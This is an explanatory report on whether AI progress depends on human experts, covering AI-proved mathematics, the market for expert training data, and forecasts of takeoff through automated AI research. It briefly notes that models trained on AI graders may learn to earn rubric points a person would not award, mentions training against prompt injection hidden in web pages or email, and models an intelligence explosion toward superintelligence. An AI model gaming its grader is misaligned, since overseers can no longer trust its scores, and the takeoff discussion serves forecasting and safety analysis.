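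In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) show that under certain assumptions such a system can make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially. The main condition is that theorems are well connected, so that the system can keep moving from those it has proved to new ones nearby. But the number of theorems is a poor measure of progress. A program could go on forever proving that 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 3 = 4 and so on without discovering anything. Chen and Li therefore propose choosing theorems that make the collection more diverse. *CompassPlay* (2026) tries another approach on Bailey and colleagues' 3,323 targets. It rewards a new theorem if practising on it would change the Solver in much the same direction as learning from a proof that Lean has already accepted.

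### The results of 2026

In the most prominent results of 2026, AI systems found the argument first, and Lean checked it afterwards. On September 8, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that smooth three-dimensional motion can break down by developing a singularity, a point where the equations stop giving finite values. The question had been open for roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), and is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000.

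About 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write and check the Lean version. OpenAI's staff had still helped to formalise the proofs in the company's August release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, though a model had produced the arguments. AI was also starting to take over translation into Lean, which people had done by hand for AlphaProof's olympiad problems.

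On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. It had given its model about 4,000 problems, so about 9 percent led to a published result. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63 percent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6 percent of the problems attempted.

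Around 45 percent of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code, as one would expect if the checker works. But the withdrawals alone are weak evidence, because they all came from a single error and more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code.

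The success rate is lower on a test with fixed problems and a fixed budget. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests whether an AI system can settle open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and write the proofs in Lean, with $300 to spend on each question. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 (3 percent). This rate isn't directly comparable with the one from OpenAI's October results, because Bloom chose the problems for their interest and difficulty, and OpenAI used an internal model.

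### What mathematicians still supplied

Bloom's selection is itself an expert contribution. He picked the 68 from 652 open problems on a website devoted to Erdős's questions, and mathematicians had spent decades working out which questions were worth asking. The 4,000 problems in OpenAI's collection were also ready-made targets. However, AI has started to take over some of this judgement. AI systems compiled the ranking of the "top 500" open problems, 90 of which Leech and colleagues count among the October results.

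Experts are also needed to check that formal statements mean what was intended. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Xena gives a Lean version that looks right but refers to natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, and Lean would reject any proof of it. A mistake that makes a statement trivially true is more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof even though the statement is meaningless. For example, any claim about every natural number below 0 is true because there are no such numbers.

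A reader can spot these mistakes in two lines of code, but some statements depend on thousands of lines. A recent attempt to state the Hodge conjecture, another of the million-dollar problems, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib. The company Axiom used AI to write and prove a formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. Its meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

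Someone also has to compare the formal statement with the paper. Of 290 results in the October release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper, so Lean has not confirmed the main result. OpenAI had never said otherwise, and Xena's author sees no reason to think the remaining comparisons will fail. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), all experienced users of Lean, welcome AI's help but warn that formalising everything in a hurry would probably do "lasting damage".

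AI may depend on experts most through their earlier work, and this has already led to disputes over credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on problems related to Navier–Stokes. They relied heavily on AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex, and had a breakthrough on August 15. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it started on September 1, after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. Buckmaster says that information about their work had reached OpenAI before it sent its first prompt, and that the two teams' approaches were similar.

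Even if the rumour contained no mathematics, it was useful because it suggested that a solution might be within reach, a judgement that a laboratory would otherwise need an expert to make. However, OpenAI tried its model on all the open Millennium problems, so it did not rely on the rumour to choose one. *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it* (Mackenzie, 2026) reports a second controversy, over OpenAI's work on the gaps between prime numbers, where a person had just set a record.

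The search for unusual elliptic curves is the clearest case of AI extending a human method. Elliptic curves are equations of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. For example, the curve *y*² = *x*³ − 2 passes through the point (3, 5). The straight line that touches the curve there meets it again where *x* = 129/100, and repeating such steps gives infinitely many fractional solutions. A curve's rank is the number of independent starting points needed to produce all its fractional solutions this way, and nobody knows whether rank has an upper limit.

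Noam Elkies of Harvard found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and it took 18 years to reach 29. In August 2026, Alpöge and the engineer Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and 31. By November, AI-assisted searches through about 10 billion billion curves had found three of rank at least 32, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI. All the new records came from a technique Elkies introduced in 2006, which finds promising curves by slicing a particular surface.

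Samuel Li, an engineer and amateur number theorist, has extended the technique a little by finding several other surfaces that work about as well. Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, had half expected a new record every week after August, but that hasn't happened, and none of the searchers appears to have a method for reaching ever higher ranks. His colleague Blair Butler thinks settling whether ranks are bounded will take a "genuine new idea". AI sped up the search enormously in a few months, much as AlphaGo Zero improved rapidly in its first days of practice, but it has not yet replaced the idea behind the search.

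Mathematicians would also like to understand what AI systems have proved. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that people could do many new things with the ideas in the October papers if they understood them, but adds that they could instead leave understanding and applying the ideas to AI. Human understanding matters for further progress in mathematics only if AI systems cannot build on one another's results without human help. The October results already depended on one another, since two of the withdrawn manuscripts had built on a third, and this dependence also shows how an unchecked error can spread.

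### What the laboratories have disclosed

AlphaProof's developers published its training method in *Nature*, but developers have said much less about the general-purpose models that followed. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes Google as saying that it trained its model for the 2025 olympiad on data on theorem proving and multi-step reasoning, and also gave it good solutions to earlier problems and general hints. Google did not say how much of this material experts had written for this purpose.

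In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved an 80-year-old Erdős problem about points at equal distances. OpenAI described the model as general-purpose rather than trained specifically for mathematics, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. It may still have learned from a large amount of expert mathematics, including solutions that the company paid for. For the October release, OpenAI published the number of problems attempted and an estimate of the computing used, but gave the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. None of this shows whether the model practised with Lean during training or how many of its training examples came from mathematicians.

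Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether the model had trained on his Codex sessions, which contained all the drafts for his project. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its researchers and agents did not access the mathematicians' specific private data. At first the company could not rule out that anonymised data from the mathematicians' use of its products had helped to improve its models, but there is no evidence that this model was trained on the private drafts. Lean can verify the proof, but it can't show which ideas the model took from people.

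## The market for expert training data

Developers publish little about the expert material they use to train their models, but their purchases show what they think they still need. A company that could train a good legal model without lawyers would have little reason to keep paying them. Mercor is a San Francisco company that hires professionals to produce training data. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70 percent more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91 percent of that revenue came from companies that build general-purpose AI models. Mercor's main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

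### From labels to professional judgement

A decade ago, most paid data work was labelling, such as drawing boxes around the cars in a photograph, and almost anyone could learn it in a few minutes. Chatbots created demand for writers and raters. Phoenix's *Their New Job Is Teaching AI to Replace Them* (2026), a Chinese translation of an investigation by the journalist Josh Dzieza, describes how companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI hired thousands of people to write the replies a helpful assistant would give and to rate a chatbot's answers. Models trained on these ratings became good at sounding intelligent but were often too unreliable for real work. A rater without legal training can tell whether an answer about a contract reads well, but not whether a court would enforce the clause it recommends.

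A computer can test code by running it, but no comparable test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI developers began paying professionals to write rubrics, which are detailed lists of criteria for good work. Other people write an example answer that meets the criteria, or explain each step that led to it in the style of a chatbot reasoning to itself. Some write "stumpers", requests that the current model can't handle, because a developer learns little from another task that its model already does well.

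Mercor calls the most elaborate projects "world-building". A team of lawyers, bankers or consultants acts out the work of a real office, with its own email accounts and calendars. The team produces a hundred or more documents about an invented business, such as a mining company considering a move into data centres. A second team then looks for tasks in this setting that the model fails, and writes new rubrics and reference answers for them.

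Pay varies widely. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October 2026. *Demystifying Mercor* (Zhou, 2026), a Chinese profile of the company, describes an advertisement offering $70 to $80 an hour to lawyers who had practised in China, and a project on short videos that paid $21.

Developers now buy professional judgement, but they also still buy simpler kinds of work. One former tutor whom Dzieza interviewed plays recorded conversations at a tenth of their normal speed and marks, to the millisecond, when each speaker starts and stops. In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*, Horgan (2026) quotes a recruiting email from late November that sought "generalists" for Mercor to write prompts and reference answers and to grade a model's reasoning.

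### From a banker's spreadsheet to a reward

El Chmouri (2025), in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload*, reported for Bloomberg that more than 100 former investment bankers were building financial spreadsheets for OpenAI's Project Mercury. The spreadsheets covered transactions such as stock-market listings and restructurings. Applicants talked to an AI chatbot for about twenty minutes, then took a test on financial statements and another on building a spreadsheet. Those who passed earned $150 an hour.

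Each banker had to submit one plainly worded request a week, along with a spreadsheet that answered it. The spreadsheet had to follow the industry's conventions, down to putting percentages in italics. A reviewer commented on it, the banker fixed any problems, and the finished work went into OpenAI's systems.

Bloomberg's account ends there, but developers usually train on such material in one of two ways. The simpler is to have the model imitate the banker's work. The other is to turn the request into a practice task with a rubric. Suppose it concerns a company with 100 million shares that will sell 20 million new ones at $15 each and pay its banks 5 percent of the proceeds. The banker might write these criteria:

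| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| The company receives $285 million after fees | 3 |
| The company is worth $1.8 billion after the sale, counting all 120 million shares | 3 |
| Changing the share price updates every later figure | 3 |
| Percentages are in italics | 1 |

The model in training attempts the task eight times. One attempt leaves out the new shares but is otherwise correct, so it earns 7 points out of 10 and a reward of 0.7. If the average reward is 0.5, training makes that attempt more likely, including its mistake. Training reinforces an attempt with a full score more strongly, so the mistake should become rarer over many rounds.

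Another AI model often does the grading. Zhou reports that Mercor told *Time* that AI graders agreed with human reviewers 89 percent of the time on APEX, its tests of professional work. If that rate held for each criterion, a grader would disagree with a person on roughly one criterion in nine. A model trained on this grader's rewards may then learn to earn points that a person would not have given.

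Rubrics are attractive because an expert's work on one rubric can be used to grade many attempts. Suppose the banker and reviewer spend twelve hours on the task at $150 an hour, for a total of $1,800. If the model makes eight attempts in each of 100 rounds, the expert pay comes to $2.25 an attempt. Having a banker grade all 800 attempts by hand, at half an hour each, would cost $60,000.

### What developers spend

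SiliconANGLE (2025) put Mercor's annualised revenue at $100 million in March 2025 and over $450 million that September. *The AI “Data Factory” Behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (Qiezi, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, puts it at $2 billion in June 2026. About two thirds of the revenue goes to contractors. Mercor was paying them over $1.5 million a day in November 2025 (Slashdot, *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*) and more than $4 million a day by August 2026 (The Star, *The work of helping AI destroy work*, 2026).

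Investors expect this to continue. Mercor's chief executive announced on November 10 that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) gives valuations for two competitors, Surge and Turing, and *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) covers a third. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale, which implies a valuation of about $29 billion.

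| Company | Valuation | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | about $29 billion | June 2025 |
| Surge AI | $25 billion | 2025 |
| Mercor | $20 billion | November 2026 |
| Snorkel AI | $3.5 billion | September 2026 |
| Turing | $2.2 billion | reported February 2026 |

Mercor's growth overstates the growth of the whole market, because some of its business came from a competitor, Scale. Several customers reportedly left Scale after the sale to Meta, presumably because Meta could learn from Scale's task lists where their models were weak. Mercor has since lost Meta as a customer because of a security breach, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026).

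Developers as a group spend billions of dollars a year on external data and tens of billions on computing, according to Transformer. Some of the computing money, around 20 percent by some guesses, goes to generating data. At that rate, a developer with a computing budget of $20 billion would spend $4 billion on generating data, several times what all of Mercor's customers together paid it in the first half of 2026.

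Developers buy expert data when they expect it to be worth its price, so their spending doesn't show whether they could do without it. Data may be indispensable despite its small share of spending, since an essential input can be cheap. The market's rapid growth doesn't show that progress would stop without experts, because when rivals are spending tens of billions on computing, even a slight advantage can justify paying lawyers large sums for training data.

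### What the sellers say

Companies that sell expert data profit from the belief that experts remain necessary, so their own claims that experts are needed are weak evidence. Foody, a chief executive who had just raised $750 million, writes that as models become more capable, "the demand for specialized, domain-specific knowledge compounds." He may be right, but he was unlikely to say otherwise given his financial interest.

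Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* uses a language model to match questions from 29 benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) to the 18,797 tasks in the US government's catalogue of occupations. Only 924 tasks, about 5 percent, had at least five matching questions. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90 percent of their working hours on tasks that these tests barely cover or miss entirely. The tests cover lawyers' work well but very little of what legal secretaries do.

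This is a fair argument that nobody knows how good AI is at most jobs, but it doesn't show that AI needs experts in all of them, because a model may already do an untested task well. Mercor also left out tests that the best models have nearly mastered, which removes many of the tasks where AI needs the least help. Mercor acknowledges that an incomplete list of benchmarks makes coverage look lower than it is.

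### Shrinking budgets and vanishing projects

The contractors' experience suggests the opposite. A writer whom Dzieza calls Katya was hired to write questions, ideal answers and rubrics, but the project stopped two days later. A supervisor eventually told the team that the client had cancelled it. A later project was almost identical but paid $8 an hour less, and she also had to find questions the model couldn't answer correctly, in the same amount of time. In November 2025 a Mercor project on Meta's short videos, code-named Musen, ended suddenly. Contractors told *Forbes* that its Slack group had once had over 5,000 members, and that some of them were offered similar work at $16 an hour instead of $21. Mercor disputed the reporting, and Foody later said that the company had told recruits the project was temporary.

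Longreads, in its summary of Dzieza's article, concludes that any particular job will last only until machines can imitate it, even if the number of people doing data work keeps growing. That fits Mercor's revenue, which rose steeply while individual projects started and ended. But it is hard to tell from a cancellation alone why the client lost interest. The model may have learned the skill, or the data may not have helped.

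Falling time limits are similarly ambiguous. A retail specialist who wrote stumpers had eight hours for each task, then five, then three and a half. If the quality had held up, developers would have been getting more than twice as many tasks for each hour of her time. She kept up by switching off the time-tracking software and asking ChatGPT and Copilot how to change her request so that they would fail it. Data companies strictly forbid using chatbots this way, because their customers are paying for human knowledge and training on AI output risks model collapse. An unknown share of what developers buy as expertise therefore comes from chatbots.

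Mercor's forecasts imply that model developers will spend far more on its services by 2030, even though it expects their share of its revenue to fall from 91 percent to under a third as banks and other large companies begin to buy. The company told investors that its total revenue would be nearly $69 billion in 2030. If model developers accounted for 30 percent of that, they would pay Mercor about $21 billion, roughly eighteen times the annual rate of $1.1 billion in early 2026. The forecast may be wildly optimistic, but it doesn't suggest that Mercor expects developers to need experts less.

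Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, was about 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and the company expects it to reach 56 percent by 2030. This forecast suggests that Mercor plans to sell more software and reusable tasks for each hour of expert work, though it may only hope to pay less or charge more.

### Practice environments and the shortage of specialists

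In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a company that had recreated hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in. According to Qiezi, some researchers think such environments could replace human feedback for certain tasks. An environment with automatic scoring can mark far more attempts than a human rater can.

Building an environment takes a good deal of skilled work. For a set of programming tests that Mercor released in March, engineers wrote 500 to 1,000 lines of ordinary system logs for each fault-finding task and hid 10 to 20 lines showing symptoms of the fault among them. They also set up the chat messages, the monitoring software and a reference solution. In October, Surge released 50 environments for tax work containing 1,789 files in total, about 36 each.

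One case in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) shows what the tax experts contributed. A client called Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. Up to $250,000 of her profit is tax-free if she has lived there for at least two of the five years before the sale. An AI agent correctly told her that both dates qualified, but it did not mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which would matter a great deal if the sale fell through. The expert knew that a good adviser would bring this up. Once somebody has thought of it, a criterion requiring the warning takes one sentence to write, and a program could check the date.

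Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several leading developers, told Transformer that human expertise severely limits how fast this work can go. One of his projects trains models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email the model will read. The tasks have to come from red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, and McIntyre said there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire." Recording experts at their normal work doesn't solve the problem, because the recordings are probably too unstructured for current training methods. He thought this might eventually change, but warned that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop."

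McIntyre also sells environments and benefits if customers think they are hard to make. But he was describing a constraint on his own company, and his account is more specific than Foody's. It doesn't contradict Dzieza's scenes of contractors begging supervisors for more hours and rushing to claim each new batch of tasks, because the two accounts concern different people. Plenty of graduates can write a rubric for an advertisement, and their pay is falling, while very few people can invent an attack that a leading model has never seen. Mercor says it has a database of five million registered experts, but that doesn't help much if a project needs fifty people and only forty exist.

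### More hours or more from each hour

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the AI researcher Beren Millidge both draw on the rising spending on expert data in arguments about takeoff. The rise could mean that models depend on experts as much as ever, so that each new skill requires another large purchase. It could also mean that an hour of expert work now achieves so much, through rubrics and environments, that developers find it worth buying for tasks they would previously have ignored. Similarly, better steam engines made coal worth burning in places where the old engines had cost too much to run.

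Suppose a developer buys a million expert hours at $50 each one year and two million at $100 each the next. Its spending rises from $50 million to $200 million. If its models gain 10 points on a test of professional work in the first year and 40 in the second, the number of hours bought per point falls from 100,000 to 50,000. If they gain 10 points in both years, the number of hours per point rises to 200,000, although spending is the same as in the first case.

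The public figures are not even enough to work out how many hours developers buy. Mercor had a little over 30,000 active contractors a week in May 2026 and paid them about $2 million a day. In August it reported about the same number of contractors and payments of more than $4 million a day. Contractors were working about twice as many hours, earning about twice as much per hour, or some combination of the two. Longer hours would suggest that developers needed more of the same work, and higher hourly pay would suggest that they were buying rarer skills.

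The most useful measure would be expert hours per unit of capability gained. Scores also rise with more computing and better pretraining, so to isolate the effect of expert data, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the latest batch. Comparisons should also cover the same score range each time, such as the hours it takes to go from 50 to 80 percent on tax work, because the last few points on a test are usually the hardest. Developers can run this experiment and probably do, but they don't publish the results for professional work. The closest public evidence comes from small models and mostly from mathematics, where R-Few did about as well as General-Reasoner with a small fraction of the human questions. This supports the view that each expert hour can produce more capability, at least where a model can invent good exercises.

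The number of expert hours needed to bring a model to a given standard in a profession it has not trained on would be more direct evidence of whether AI can outgrow its need for expert data. If skills carry over between professions, the fiftieth should need far fewer hours than the fifth, and spending could eventually fall while models kept improving. If each profession needs as many hours as the last, developers would have to keep paying for the same amount of expert work in every new profession.

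Even that might be affordable. The government's catalogue has 923 occupations. If each took 100,000 expert hours at $100 an hour, the total would be about $9 billion, less than developers spend on computing in a year. Time could be the bigger obstacle in fields like McIntyre's. If only 200 people in the world have the necessary skill and each can spare five hours a week, 100,000 hours will take almost two years. Higher pay can shorten that only to the extent that they are willing to give up other work.

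## Forecasts of takeoff from automated AI research

AlphaGo Zero depended on people to design a better Go program. Most current forecasts of takeoff assume that AI will take over this kind of design work. A system that can do an AI researcher's job could build a successor that does the job better, and developers might then stop needing most of the experts they now pay.

Specialists at a July 2025 workshop hosted by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, disagreed about how likely automated AI research is to lead to takeoff. According to CSET's report *When AI Builds AI*, some thought AI research could speed up dramatically and produce extremely dangerous systems, while others saw AI as a mundane extension of the software tools researchers already use. Evidence from inside AI laboratories has since weakened the second view, but it has not settled whether the speed-up will reinforce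 itself.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, proposed three milestones in 2026 for how far AI has replaced people in a field. Each depends on what would happen if either the people or the machines stopped work:

- *Adequacy*: without people, the field would still make some progress, however slow.
- *Parity*: removing the AI would slow the field more than removing the people.
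- *Supremacy*: the field would do better without people.

Farming has not reached even the first. If nobody worked on farms, the tractors would stand idle and there would be no harvest. Chess is well past the third, because human help only makes a chess program play worse.

Suppose a laboratory makes 100 units of progress a year with its people and AI systems together. It might pass the milestones like this:

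| Stage | Progress without AI | Progress without people |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 50 | 0 |
| Adequacy | 40 | 5 |
| Parity | 30 | 31 |
| Supremacy | 5 | 101 |

The rows do not add up to 100 because people and machines each make the other more productive. Adequacy only just crosses the threshold on human workers, since in this example progress would fall by 95 percent without them. It would also be easy to miss, because no company would stop using its researchers just to test for it. Cotra thought AI research was already close to adequacy and said she wouldn't be totally shocked if it had already been reached. She guessed that parity might come a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year. She expected the production of AI, which includes chip factories and power stations, to reach the same milestones later, because machines would first have to master a huge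 range of physical work.

None of the three implies acceleration. "Parity" also has another meaning in this literature. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, Forethought, 2025) uses "AI-human cognitive parity" to compare the cognitive work of AI with that of humans, not the damage from removing either.

### When each doubling comes sooner

A better training method can be used almost immediately, while a new chip factory takes years to build. Forecasters therefore usually ask what would happen if AI improved only its own software while the supply of chips stayed fixed. Forethought calls rapid progress of this kind a software intelligence explosion.

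Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *E* the cumulative research effort behind it. Since *r* counts the doublings of *A* for each doubling of *E*:

*A* is proportional to *E*^*r*

To double *A*, researchers have to multiply *E* by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. If *r* is one half, for example, they have to quadruple *E* each time. Going from 1 unit of effort to 4 takes 3 more units, and going from 4 to 16 takes 12, four times as many.

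When AI systems do the research, doubling their efficiency also doubles the research they do each month. The next doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times the work but gets done at twice the speed, so the time it takes is:

time for the last doubling × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is above 1, the multiplier is below 1 and each doubling comes sooner than the last. Starting from a doubling that takes six months:

| *r* | Multiplier | First five doublings, in months | Time to become about 1,000 times as efficient |
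|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6, 19.7 | 27 years |
| 1 | 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2, 3.8 | 3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 20 months |

With an *r* of 0.7, the laboratory has crossed the threshold on human workers but not the one on acceleration. With an *r* of 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than 21 months. That can't happen, so *r* would have to drop at some point as the software approached whatever limits exist. The condition for acceleration is the same as in Jones's equation, where λ had to be larger than β, because *r* is λ divided by β. Kremer's illustrative values for technology as a whole give an *r* of 2.

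The value of *r* for AI software is very uncertain. In a 2025 model for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used values from about 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. At the bottom of this range, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, and at the top, about 60 percent as long. If *r* is distributed log-uniformly over this range, there is a 58 percent chance that it is above 1.

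One reason for the uncertainty is that laboratories have never improved their software with a fixed number of chips. Staff, chips and model size have grown together, and some inventions work much better in large models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each word, makes a small model 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one 4 times as efficient. Someone who compares old and new software at today's scale would credit the researchers with a fourfold gain, although most of it came from having more chips. An estimate of *r* that relies on such comparisons is too high for a world where the number of chips stops growing. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress every few months, when scale has changed little, so the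 error is small. He asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

### Waiting for experiments

A more basic objection is that AI research needs experiments, which require chips. In the formula above, research effort doubles whenever AI software becomes twice as efficient. This overstates the increase if the extra researchers have no chips to test their ideas on.

Suppose a project takes ten weeks, of which people spend six writing code and four waiting for experiment results. AI that codes a hundred times as fast would cut the project to just over four weeks, making it about two and a half times as fast. Even instantaneous coding could not get it below four weeks. Better researchers can avoid some of the waiting by choosing their experiments more carefully or running smaller ones, but small experiments give misleading results when an invention behaves differently at scale.

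Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three steps: more capable AI does more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. A shortage of computing power would weaken the second step. The strictest version of this objection is that extra labour achieves almost nothing unless chips grow equally fast. Davidson thinks this has been ruled out, because AI labour has already sped up research about twofold without any faster growth in computing. But he always found it more plausible that the shortage would matter later, once labour was far more plentiful than chips, and the twofold speed-up can't be used to test that.

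### The AI 2027 forecast

The best-known forecast of the whole transition to superintelligence accompanied AI 2027, a scenario that a small group of forecasters published in April 2025. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assumed that a "superhuman coder" would exist by March 2027 and estimated how long superintelligence would then take to arrive if training compute did not increase. They defined a superhuman coder as an AI system that a company could run on 5 percent of its computing power as thirty times as many agents as it had human researchers, with each agent doing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best coder.

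For each stage, they guessed how long human researchers would need to reach the next one without AI. They then divided this time by a "progress multiplier", the number of weeks of human-only software progress that would be made in one week with AI.

| Milestone | Median date | Multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none |
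| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | 2,000 | – |

The work in the second row would take nineteen years at the human pace, nine months at 25 times that pace, and less than one month at 250 times that pace. Because the multiplier rises as the work proceeds, the forecast is about four months.

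Kokotajlo and Lifland considered the computing-power objection. They expected superhuman coders to write code about a hundred times as fast but to speed up research as a whole only fivefold, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. They said they did not know the true figure, and they based their multipliers partly on asking AI researchers about hypothetical situations.

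The step from coder to researcher matters most for whether AI can outgrow its need for expert knowledge. The forecasters gave a 55 percent chance that the coder would lack research skills only because its practice environments had not taught them. Someone would then have to build environments with tasks such as replicating a paper or predicting an experiment's result before it runs. They warned that the right answers for such tasks are hard to establish. They gave a 30 percent chance that training would need a scientific advance, such as a way to learn from much less data or without a clear signal of success. They expected this advance to take human researchers years but not decades.

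So in the forecast, AI first crosses the threshold on human workers and then works out how to cross the one on expert data. The 80 percent range for the human-only time of the last step ran from 2.4 years to a million years, and the range for the arrival of superintelligence ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", because there was too little evidence to extrapolate from. The multipliers are therefore best read as a worked-out opinion, and they are less exact than the table makes them look.

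### METR's time horizons

The most widely used measurement of progress towards automated research is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then tests which ones an AI model can complete. A model's horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes with a 50 percent success rate. If a model completes 90 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of eight-hour tasks and 20 percent of forty-hour tasks, its horizon is eight hours, though the model itself may finish an eight-hour task in minutes.

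The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it had reached 27 hours by November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would pass a working month (about 170 hours) in late summer 2027 and a working year about thirteen months later.

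Forecasters have mostly underestimated the growth in AI time horizons. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a horizon of 24 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she wrote that this already looked too low by March, when a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. But the 95 percent interval for that estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the old task set had too few long tasks to tell strong models apart.

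The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Time horizons bear mainly on the threshold on human workers, but they can't show that AI has crossed it, because the tasks have clear goals that somebody else chose, while researchers also have to decide what is worth doing. METR's update included a few tasks that require this kind of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations designed by models useful. Models also did worse than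 people at scoring philosophical arguments. Lawyers and bankers remain employed in the data trade because of the same division between checkable work and judgement, and here too an expert had to do the grading.

### What Anthropic reports about its own research

AI laboratories can see more of the automation of AI research than outsiders can. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. It also reports that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

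Anthropic warns that an eightfold increase in code almost certainly doesn't mean an eightfold increase in productivity. A discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, explains why the increase is hard to interpret. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and each piece of finished work needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, their output could only double even if coding took no time. They would then need only twice as much code. An eightfold increase means that they have found new uses for code, some of which may be of little use.

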